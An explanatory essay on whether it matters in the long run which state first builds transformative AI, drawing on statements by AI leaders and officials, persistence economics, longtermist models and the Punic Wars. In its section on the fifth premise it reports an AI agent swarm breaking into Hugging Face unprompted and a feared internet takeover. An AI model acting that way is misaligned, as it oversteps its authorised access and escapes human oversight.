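# Does it matter in the long run which state first builds transformative AI?

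## The question and the argument behind it

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people in Washington and the American AI industry believe that the long-run future depends on which state builds it first, and that this state must be the United States, perhaps together with its democratic allies, and not China. Critics reply that technical leads fade, that societies tend to grow alike, or that a few centuries of later history erase the effects of who won. The dispute is partly about AI policy and partly about the theory of history, because it depends on how long the effects of a single victory can last.

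### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of the claim in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone without it. He compares this advantage to the one the US-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's weapons were twenty to thirty years more advanced, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a gap of that size, because AI would do a century of military research in less than a decade. He argues that a dictator with such a lead could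 conquer other countries and end the danger of coups and revolts at home with a robotic police force that never disobeys.

The heads of AI companies have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote of an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from taking the lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) puts more weight on rules than on conquest. It argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the norms for its use. The paper expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, and wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei has since called for slower progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian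 states to build AI first".

Anthropic has a commercial interest here. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That is a good reason to judge the argument by its steps rather than by the standing of the people making it, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

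The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported similar worries from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks. By September Bessent was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A few days later, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

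Chinese officials don't make the equivalent claim for China. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should promote the technology's development and governance together, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026) on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). When Amodei wrote an essay in September asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China, the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks that Stan quotes. China does want to lead. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Anthropic points to the government's AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy and the state. But a government can want to lead for ordinary reasons of wealth and security without believing that the far future depends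 on it.

Nor do the American statements rule out cooperation. In November Bessent announced a dialogue with Beijing on "superintelligence" and a direct channel through which each government would alert the other to serious incidents, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) relates. (The administration uses "superintelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the word means much less in Bessent's mouth than in Aschenbrenner's.)

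### What "first" and "which state" mean

The Industrial Revolution is a high bar for AI to match. Steam power and factories multiplied what a worker could produce, and Britain had them first, which let it overpower older and far more populous states. Anthropic describes AI with effects on this scale as a "country of geniuses in a data center" and expects it by 2028. Amodei has suggested that it might bring sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year.

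If transformative AI is defined by its effects, no test result on a particular day shows that a state has built it, and historians may be able to name the first state only afterwards. The definition also leaves open what the state must be first at. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, lists a dozen kinds of lead, from benchmark scores and cyber offence to robotics and factory use, and adds that different countries may hold different ones (*The Race to What?*, 2026). A lead matters in the long run only if the gap in capability is wide enough, and lasts long enough, to change what one state can do to another.

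"Which state" is even vaguer, because people use it to mean a people and its culture, a system of government, the leaders in office at the time, or the companies and laboratories that build the AI.

Most of the careful versions of the claim are about a state's government rather than its people. Anthropic says its concern is the CCP, not the Chinese people, and Amodei argues that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. He ranks the actors he fears in order of severity: the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democracies are on the list because AI tools need so few people to run them that a government might get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens.

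How long the effect could plausibly last depends on whether a speaker has in mind a state's leaders, its system of government, its culture or its AI developers. Leaders change the soonest. Aschenbrenner published his chapter when Joe Biden was president, and an argument based on Biden's character would have needed rewriting within a year. Aschenbrenner does mention Xi Jinping, whom he calls a dictator for life, but he bases his case on authoritarian rule in general. Systems of government usually outlive leaders, and languages and religions often outlive systems of government. AI developers could have a lasting effect because they decide what their models will refuse to do and whose orders the models will follow, and those decisions could matter a good deal if later systems inherit them. Anthropic makes this kind of point about developers when it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories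 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working close to the frontier, so the dispute is mostly about these two countries.

### The argument in five premises

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he criticizes Amodei for moving straight from "China is authoritarian" and "China might lead" to the domination of democracies. He calls this "an incomplete link chain", a phrase from competitive debating. With the missing links added, the argument runs as follows.

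1. The first state's lead becomes lasting power.
2. The candidate states would use that power differently.
3. The difference would persist: later events would not wash it out, and the states would not have grown alike anyway.
4. People can tell beforehand which result would be better.
5. The difference is large beside the other stakes.

Therefore it matters greatly, for the long run, that one particular state be first.

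Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison is meant to support Premise 1. The usual term for the extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes his definition, which requires advantages sufficient for the leader to "achieve complete world domination". Amodei argues that the leader may pull further ahead because each generation of AI helps to design the next. The size of the American lead also matters, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But being first has failed to bring lasting supremacy before. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and four years of monopoly did not settle the Cold War. If AI leads close in the same way, it will matter little in the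 long run which state was first.

A weaker version of the claim depends less on premise 1. Amodei worries that even if several powers balance one another, each could use AI to repress its people so thoroughly that they would have no hope of revolting. A state's form of government would then matter a great deal to its people, but which state built transformative AI first would matter much less.

To test premise 2, suppose that an American government won the lead and ran a drone army and a nationwide surveillance system with a handful of operators, answerable to one office. Amodei fears this kind of abuse from democracies. The country's citizens and neighbours might notice little difference from a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and infers what it would do from its record, including the camps for Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's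 freedoms. That record is reasonable evidence of how the party rules, but weaker evidence of what it would do with power that no government has ever held.

The third premise can fail in two ways. The winner's order might break up, as Mongol rule in China (1279–1368) did, and leave the world a few centuries later much as it would have been otherwise. Or both states might reach the same outcome in different ways. Amodei suggests that, just as industry made feudalism unworkable, powerful AI may make democracy the only viable form of government, at least if humanity is to have a good future. If that held as a prediction about every advanced state, a Chinese lead and an American one would both end in democracy, and the race would affect only when it arrived. Aschenbrenner's answer is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. He argues that past dictatorships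 ended because rulers depended on people who could disobey, and that machines would end that dependence.

Premise 4 concerns knowledge. Without it, the identity of the winner could still matter enormously, but nobody would know whom to back. Many Western socialists welcomed the Russian Revolution of 1917 as a liberation. They understood the revolutionaries' stated values but didn't foresee Stalin. A supporter of either side in the AI contest could make the same kind of mistake. Aschenbrenner tries to avoid this difficulty by claiming less. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so trusts institutions that allow experiment and correct their own mistakes. This is a better argument than an appeal to superior values, but it still assumes that the institutions would keep correcting mistakes once their own government held unmatched power.

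The fifth premise compares this stake with others, above all loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and no state directs them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. If something like that happened on a larger scale, it would matter little whether the swarm's builders were in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then treating it as an obedient instrument of states when he discusses China.

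Aschenbrenner would reply that the two stakes are connected, since a country two years ahead has time to stop for safety work and a country two months ahead doesn't. This is a sound argument about the size of the lead, but a China two years ahead would have the same time. It favours the United States only if American developers would use the time better. Amodei makes that claim in a passage that Bauschard quotes, where he says that CCP-associated projects will run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing.

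The argument needs all five premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about 33% for the conclusion (0.8⁵). The premises can also be partly true, and a one-in-three chance of shaping the whole future would still matter a great deal.

Accepting even the full conclusion does not commit a government to going faster. Trump cites the danger of a Chinese lead when he plays down the need to check AI development, while Amodei accepts the same danger but wants to slow down as far as the American lead allows. Bauschard also sees a risk that Beijing, faced with an overwhelming American lead, would think it was running out of time and act against Taiwan or the American AI effort itself.

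Nobody can yet observe how long the effects of an AI lead last, so people who want evidence on the third premise turn to cases such as the Punic Wars, in which Rome destroyed its rival Carthage. Historians can follow the consequences of such ancient wars across two thousand years.

Three terms recur in that work, and Effective Thesis' *Historical Persistence and Contingency*, a guide for students choosing research topics, uses the first two for much the same purpose:

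- Contingency: an outcome is contingent if it could easily have gone otherwise.
- Persistence: how long the effect of an event lasts.
- Convergence: societies that start out different come to share values or institutions.

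## Path dependence and how long early events keep their effect

The events that people remember as turning points tend to be ones that could have gone differently and whose effects lasted. An event can have one of these properties without the other, and the claim that one particular state must build transformative AI first depends on both.

Effective Thesis treats contingency as the degree to which a feature of the world can be attributed to a particular agent's decision at a particular time.

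On 9 August 1945 an American crew set out to drop an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Kokura, but haze and smoke hid the target, so they bombed Nagasaki instead. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) points out that both Nagasaki and Hiroshima had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The loss to the dead and their families was permanent, but this highly contingent event left no obvious trace in the sizes of Japanese cities by 1960.

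Farming, by contrast, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, and Ord concludes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that it was bound to happen. No single band of foragers could have prevented it by choosing not to farm, yet its effects have lasted about ten thousand years. Transformative AI could likewise have enormous, permanent effects that are much the same whoever builds it first.

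A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on early events, and not only on lasting conditions such as climate, soil and coastline. The size of Nagasaki doesn't seem to have been path-dependent, since people returned after the war for the same reasons they had lived there before it. The side of the road people drive on is path-dependent. Britain's geography doesn't favour the left, but once most drivers keep left, every new driver has a strong reason to do the same.

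### Two models of an early event

The mathematician George Pólya studied a process in which early luck has a permanent effect. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this. Over thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles near a level that varies from one run to the next, with every level between 0 and 100% equally likely.

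An equivalent description of the urn makes it easy to calculate how much a red first draw helps red. Chance picks the final share of red, x, at the start, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and every draw is then red with probability x. This produces the same sequences of colours with the same probabilities as the urn does. The chance that the first draw is red and x is above 1/2 is the area under the line y = x between 1/2 and 1, which is 3/8. The chance that the first draw is red and x is below 1/2 is the area between 0 and 1/2, which is 1/8. A red first draw therefore raises red's chance of a final majority from 1/2 to 3/4, and on average the later draws neither strengthen nor undo that advantage.

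Later draws matter much less. The first draw shifts the expected final share by a third, because it leaves the urn either two-thirds red or one-third red. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a draw shifts the expected share by only about one percentage point. If the urn had started with 100 balls of each colour, a red first draw would have raised the chance of a red majority only from 50% to about 53%. The first draw matters so much because the urn is nearly empty. The state that first builds transformative AI, however, will do so in a world already full of governments, laws and religions. Supporters of the race in effect believe that the technology creates a new, nearly empty urn.

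Many other processes return towards a trend after a disturbance, so the effects of early events wash out. Suppose a war leaves a province 40% poorer than it would otherwise have been, and half of the remaining gap closes every century. After t years the gap is 40% × 2^(−t/100). After 2,200 years, roughly the time since Rome and Carthage fought, the gap has halved 22 times and is about 4.2 million times smaller. What remains is about one hundred-thousandth of one per cent, which no historian could detect.

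The share of an early effect that survives is very sensitive to its half-life, so knowing that the effect fades isn't enough to estimate how much will remain. With a half-life of 500 years, about 5% of the original effect would survive after 2,200 years, and with one of 1,000 years about 22% would.

Other processes have no pull in either direction. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that the quality of a society's moral values drifts up or down at random. A one-step improvement today would leave the society one step higher, on average, at every later date. But the drift would soon be much larger than the step, so nobody looking at the society a thousand years later could tell that the improvement had happened.

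Pólya's urn is a reasonable model for things people adopt because others already have them, such as languages, scripts, religions and technical standards. Children learn the language spoken around them, which is how Latin could outlive the empire that spread it. Population and income fit the reverting model better, at least within a country, because land, harbours and trade routes survive most disasters and investment flows to places where capital has become scarce.

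A ruling party chooses its own recruits and writes the schoolbooks, so each generation of officials tends to produce another like it. But lost wars, debts, succession disputes and the example of richer neighbours all weaken this tendency, and no system of government has been as durable as the major religions.

A short-lived advantage can also have lasting effects. The American occupation of Japan lasted less than seven years. In February 1946 General MacArthur's staff drafted a constitution in about a week, and Japan then went more than 75 years without amending it. The war's effect on Japanese law has therefore outlasted its effect on city populations, which faded within about a decade. Someone who expects an AI lead to last only a few years could still think it important if the leader used those years to write rules that others kept using.

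### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The economic historian Paul David made path dependence famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which argued that the standard keyboard layout owes its position to events in the late nineteenth century rather than to its merits. Remington began making typewriters with an early form of the layout in 1873. Typists learned it because employers had these machines, and employers bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining a typist cost much more than rebuilding a machine, so manufacturers adapted their keyboards to the typists. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

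Brian Arthur supplied the theory in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. At first everyone follows their own taste. If a long enough run of buyers who prefer A happens to arrive early, A's lead grows until even those who prefer B do better by choosing A, and from then on every buyer chooses it. The order of arrival decides which technology wins, and the winner may be the one that serves everyone worse in the long run.

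Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the best-known example was wrong. They obtained the Navy report and found the experiments badly designed, and they noted that Dvorak, who held the patent, was a naval officer and the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and afterwards they improved less than QWERTY typists who received the same extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a standard is much worse than an available alternative, somebody can make money by organizing the switch, and that a large employer or a typewriter manufacturer could easily have paid for retraining.

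"The Fable of the Keys" argues convincingly that there is little good evidence that Dvorak's keyboard is better than QWERTY. But its evidence concerns how much the world loses by using QWERTY, not whether a different start would have led to a different keyboard. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s and now appears on phones that have no moving keys, which is good evidence of persistence, whether or not the layout is efficient. The choice of QWERTY may have been contingent and lasting but still have mattered little.

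We have less reason to expect the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe to work in politics. A company can profit by selling a better keyboard to anyone who wants it, but a political movement that offers a better system of government has to overcome those already in power, who may lose everything if the system changes.

### Studies of persistence

Since the early 2000s, economists have looked for lasting effects of past events by comparing places that an event affected with otherwise similar places that it didn't.

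Melissa Dell studied the lasting effects of forced labor in colonial Peru in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This system, the mita, applied only inside a fixed boundary. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary with districts just outside it, along stretches where the land and people had been similar. Two centuries after the mita was abolished, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and stunted growth in children was about six percentage points more common.

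Dell attributes the mita's lasting effect to land ownership. The authorities kept large estates out of the mita districts because landowners would have competed with the mines for labour. Large estates grew up outside the boundary, and their owners had secure titles and enough influence to get roads built. Farmers inside the boundary still have worse roads and sell less of what they grow.

The boundary makes this an unusually clean comparison, but the mita lasted 239 years, which gave it far more opportunity to reshape the region than a single event, such as a victory or a change of ruler, would have. Dell's result is therefore good evidence about what happens after a long-lasting institution ends, but much weaker evidence about whether one event can start something lasting.

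Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth went back further in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people across Germany accused Jews of poisoning wells, and mobs in many towns, though not all, murdered their Jewish neighbours. Voigtländer and Voth compared about 320 towns and found that roughly 8% of those with a plague-era pogrom saw attacks on Jews in the 1920s, compared with about 1% of the rest. The towns with medieval pogroms also gave the Nazi Party more votes, deported more of their Jewish residents and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many of these towns had expelled their Jews in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so hatred seems to have passed from parents to children for generations with hardly any Jews present.

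This finding concerns a cultural trait over nearly 600 years, so it is closer than Dell's to what supporters of the AI race mean by values. But it has limits. Attacks in the 1920s were rare, about twenty in all, so the difference between 8% and 1% depends on a few cases. The pogroms of 1349 may have been a symptom of older local hatred, in which case they didn't cause what came later. And the link was weak or absent in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, because people who had to deal with outsiders, or who came from elsewhere, didn't carry on the local tradition.

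### Divided Germany and Korea

Neither study separates the effect of government from that of culture. Comparisons within Germany and Korea come closer, because in each case outside powers imposed two opposed systems on one people.

The border between North and South Korea began in August 1945, when two American colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, had about half an hour to propose a line between the American and Soviet occupation zones. They used a *National Geographic* map and chose the 38th parallel. The North had more of the heavy industry at the time, but by 2000 income per head was about $16,000 in the South and $1,000 in the North (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, 2005).

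A difference in culture that hardly existed in 1945 can't explain a sixteenfold gap. The gap therefore supports the second premise of the argument about AI, that it can matter enormously which system of government prevails. It doesn't show that democracy made the difference, because the South was under authoritarian rule for most of the years in which it pulled ahead, and held its first free presidential election for a generation only in 1987. It also doesn't show whether a regime's effects last after the regime has gone, since the Kim family still governs the North.

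Germany does provide evidence on what happens afterwards, because East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were sick, old or unemployed. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even allowing for differences in income, and the gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. But the gap was closing at a pace that would eliminate it within one to two generations.

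Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann cast doubt on part of this in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020). They showed that the two sides of the later border already differed before the war. The future East had a larger working class, more women in work and lower church attendance. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. So some of the differences that look like effects of communism existed before it, and some reflect who stayed in the East.

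Their criticism suggests that the regime itself had a smaller effect on attitudes, and that effect was already fading. Forty years of one-party rule, with control of every school and newspaper, produced differences of opinion that a few decades under another system could largely remove. Korea and Germany together suggest that a regime's effects are very large while it lasts and fade fairly quickly after it ends. If this is true in general, how long a winner's influence lasts depends mostly on how long its system stays in power. But two countries over eighty years are a narrow basis for a general rule, and East Germans joined a much larger and richer state that shared their language.

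### Kelly's critique and the replies

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) raised a more basic doubt about the whole method. Economists judge such results mainly by the t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a value above 2 counts as significant, because chance alone should produce one only about 5% of the time. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4 or 5, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

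The 5% figure assumes that each town or district is a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring places are not. Kelly asks the reader to picture a map on which height stands for average income. Rich towns tend to lie near other rich towns, so the map shows rolling hills rather than isolated spikes. A map of something unrelated from the past, such as medieval heresy trials, will also show rolling hills. If the two maps are overlaid, there's a fair chance that the few big hills on one will fall on the hills of the other, or in its valleys. A standard regression would count every town on those hills as separate evidence that the two are related.

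Kelly measured the size of the problem by generating pairs of unrelated random landscapes and comparing them at 200 points. When the similarity between neighbouring points faded over three-tenths of the map's width, nearly half of the comparisons gave a t-statistic above 2 and a quarter gave one above 3. The t-statistic would have had to reach 5.5, rather than the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level. The problem is worse for real places because they cluster together. On the map of historic African homelands, almost a quarter of the comparisons between random landscapes gave t-statistics above 5.

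Kelly judged only about a quarter of 27 studies from leading journals to be robust. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then applied basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. The estimates were less certain than the researchers had believed, and they were also too large because the researchers had mistaken broad patterns, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, for the effects of particular events.

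In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) developed a fuller test and applied it to 30 studies. They fitted a flexible surface over the map to account for broad geographical patterns, then divided the places into large regions, usually four, and treated each region as roughly one independent piece of evidence. Only two of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5% level, one from a study of the Inquisition and the other from a study of folklore.

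They reported how much the p-values rose. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. It rose from 0.001 to 0.19 for the regression they took from Dell's paper on Peru, and from 0.012 to 0.07 for the one from Voigtländer and Voth's paper on Germany. A simpler correction for latitude and longitude had left the German result unchanged, but not the Peruvian one.

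These figures don't refute either study. With only four regions, a t-statistic must reach 3.2 to count as significant, so the test will often miss real effects of moderate size. Conley and Kelly re-examined one regression from each paper and say they aren't trying to disprove individual findings. They conclude about the legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". But they also found that in two-thirds of the studies the estimated effect changed sign in at least one region. If a past event shapes the present through a general mechanism, we would expect it to do so across regions.

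Voth, one of the economists whose work is in dispute, gives the main reply in *Persistence*. He concedes that researchers have often credited the wrong cause, or tried different specifications until something looked significant. He still concludes that persistence is real, questions whether the recent critiques are valid, and wants research to turn to mechanisms and to the conditions under which persistence breaks down. The breakdown in Germany's trading cities is one such finding. It is more informative than another correlation because it suggests what sustained the old attitudes elsewhere.

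The critics have largely won the narrower statistical point. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, proved that very strong dependence between neighbouring places produces spuriously significant results even with the corrections economists normally use. Voth himself then co-wrote a practical guide to their remedies, *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2025). A persistence study that ignores the problem is now hard to defend.

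All these studies compare some places with others, so they can detect only effects that differ from place to place, and better statistics can't remove that limit. If an event changed every region alike, the studies would find nothing, because there would be no unaffected region to compare with. One state's victory in a contest over AI would presumably affect the whole world, so even flawless studies of Peruvian districts and German towns would bear on it only indirectly, by showing how quickly institutions and attitudes change once the original pressure has gone.

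### Influence over very long periods

Philosophers came to the same problem through longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions would affect the very distant future. This view requires some present actions to have effects that last for thousands or millions of years, and its critics doubt that many do.

Extinction is the clearest example of an event with permanent effects. Longtermists use the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how well the future goes that isn't caused by extinction. It must be a very long-lasting and morally important change, and one that wouldn't have happened soon anyway. For example, a better constitution is not a trajectory change if the next government would have adopted the same one.

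Ord draws a curve of the value humanity achieves each year, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left, so everything happens a little sooner. An "enhancement" raises the curve by a fixed proportion forever.

The difference between them is large. Suppose that humanity lasts another 10,000 years, that each year at the present level is worth 1 unit, and that each later year is worth 2. Bringing the future forward by two years gains about 2 units, because it replaces two years at the present level with two at the later one. Making every future year 1% better gains about 200. Bringing the future forward could even do harm, because if the end of civilization also comes two years sooner, the only effect is the loss of two years at the present level.

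A lead in AI could change when the technology arrives or how good the following years are. If the second state would have built much the same technology two years later and used it in much the same way, the winner has only made it arrive earlier. Winning is worth as much as its supporters think only if it changes the quality of the years that follow and the loser was not about to make the same change. Ord thinks many proposed enhancements fail this test because someone would eventually have made the improvement.

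He adds a decay curve to allow for effects that fade, and suggests calling a change "lasting" if it covers at least a tenth of humanity's future. If humanity survives for a million years, that means 100,000 years, which is longer than farming has existed. People who argue about AI and "the long run" may mean anything from a century to 100,000 years, and evidence that would settle the question for a century can be nearly worthless for the longer period.

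Tarsney asks how quickly influence can fade before it stops being worth pursuing. Suppose an action puts the world into a better state. Tarsney assumes that the difference lasts until some later event either ends that state or would have brought it about even without the action. If such events arrive at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt). This is the same curve as in the example of the impoverished province, where a half-life of 100 years corresponds to r of about 0.007. But the province's loss shrinks a little every year, whereas Tarsney's difference stays at full strength until an event removes it.

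Tarsney compares spending a $1 million grant on saving lives now, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on slightly reducing the risk of human extinction. If humanity stays on Earth, the second option is worth roughly p × v / r, where p is the change in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilization per year, and r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel the grant's effect. Tarsney deliberately picks a tiny p, two in a hundred trillion, and sets v at 600,000 times the value of the first option. The second option is then better only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. If humanity spreads to the stars, the future is so much larger that r only has to be below about 0.000135, or one such event every 7,400 years.

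These thresholds apply to the $1 million grant. A government decision that settled which state led in AI might shift the probabilities far more, and a larger p allows a higher r. With more generous assumptions about p and v, Tarsney gets a threshold of 0.006 a year even for a civilization that never leaves Earth.

Two parts of the model do carry over. Tarsney requires "complement persistence", which means that the alternative must last as well. For an American victory to matter in the long run, a Chinese-led order would have to endure as well as an American-led one. If the Chinese-led order would have turned into something similar after a century, the American victory made only a century's difference. Many defenders of the race argue at length that a dictatorship with advanced AI would be stable, which is an argument for complement persistence. They say much less about why a democratic order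 would last.

The other is the effect of uncertainty about r. Suppose, for illustration, that systems of government fall once every 300 years on average. The chance that one survives for 2,200 years is then about 1 in 1,500. But if there's a 10% chance that AI would let the winner's system last forever, the overall chance of survival is slightly above 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of permanence. For dates far enough ahead, the answer therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks lock-in is, and hardly at all on how often states have fallen in the past. Tarsney finds the same pattern in the case for longtermism. Allowing for uncertainty makes the case stronger, but it may then rest on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, and Tarsney thinks a reasonable person might refuse to act on those.

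Thorstad is more sceptical. He argues that for most actions, large long-term effects are so much less likely than small ones that they add little to the expected value. He draws on the same literature on persistence, in which economists found that half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, there were no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least. He acknowledges a few dozen apparently lasting effects, such as those of the plough on the roles of men and women and of the slave trade on trust in Africa, but notes that many of them are disputed.

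The bombing studies measure population and income, the features most likely to return to trend, so they provide little evidence about laws, borders or religions. A count of published findings can't show how rare lasting effects are, because nobody knows how many events economists would have to examine to get a fair sample. If the critics of persistence studies are right that the data can't settle whether early events have lasting effects, the data also can't establish that such effects are rare.

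Thorstad has a separate argument that holds even if some effects last. He doesn't doubt that Rome's sack of Carthage changed the lives of people today, but he thinks it very hard to say whether the change was for better or worse. When the evidence is this thin, the possible benefits and harms of an action largely cancel in any estimate of its value, which he calls "washing out". The argument applies with some force to confident claims about which state's victory would be better a thousand years from now.

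He accepts that some decisions escape both objections, such as the US Congress's decision in the 1990s to begin funding a search for dangerous asteroids. The search cost $70 million and has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Its long-term value is easy to defend because extinction is permanent and almost everyone can agree that it would be bad. If the wrong state won, billions of people would still be alive and might later undo its victory, so the effects would be permanent only if the winner could stop them and their descendants.

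## The Punic Wars as a test case

Rome and Carthage fought three wars between 264 and 146 BC for control of the western Mediterranean. Phoenicians from what is now Lebanon had founded Carthage, near modern Tunis, and "Punic" comes from the Latin word for Phoenician.

Whether Carthage could have won the Punic Wars is a separate question from whether its victory would have changed history in the long run, though popular accounts tend to treat them as one. How close a war was does not determine how large its consequences were.

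### The three wars

The first war (264–241 BC) was about Sicily. Carthage had the strongest navy in the region, while Rome controlled the Italian peninsula but had almost no warships. According to the Greek historian Polybius, quoted in History Skills' *Historical sources on the First Punic War*, the Romans built a hundred quinqueremes (large oared warships) and twenty smaller triremes, although their shipwrights had no experience with quinqueremes. Polybius also reports that the Romans copied a Carthaginian ship that had run aground.

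Storms and defeats destroyed several Roman fleets, and by 242 BC the treasury couldn't pay for another. According to the passage of Polybius in Novo Scriptorium's *Romans vs Carthaginians* (2019), leading citizens paid for the ships instead, one ship per person or group of two or three, and Rome would repay them if all went well. Their 200 ships cut off the Carthaginian army in Sicily and ended the war. *First Punic War*, on the history site Livius, estimates that a million people had died.

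In the second war (218–201 BC), the Carthaginian general Hannibal marched from Spain across the Alps and destroyed several Roman armies. He stayed in Italy for about fifteen years without taking Rome. Meanwhile the Romans conquered Carthage's territory in Spain and landed in Africa, where they beat Hannibal at Zama in 202. Carthage survived, but it gave up its overseas possessions and all but ten of its warships.

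By 149 BC Carthage was a thriving commercial city again, with 500,000 people, according to First Things' *Empires in Eclipse*. To avoid a third war, the Carthaginians handed over hostages and weapons. The Romans then ordered them to abandon the city and settle inland. They refused, and held out for three years. In 146 the Romans burned Carthage and killed or enslaved its inhabitants. Over a century later they built their own city on the site and removed the top of the old citadel hill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hannibal's Home*. Very few Carthaginian writings survive, so most of what we know about Carthage comes from its enemies.

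### Could Carthage have won?

On the usual view, Carthage came closest to winning at Cannae in south-eastern Italy, where Hannibal's 50,000 men faced more than 80,000 Romans and allies in 216 BC. His centre gave ground, the Romans pushed in after it, his African infantry closed in on them from both sides, and his cavalry struck from behind. Livy's *History of Rome*, written about two centuries later, gives the Roman dead as 45,500 infantry and 2,700 cavalry. Polybius gives about 70,000.

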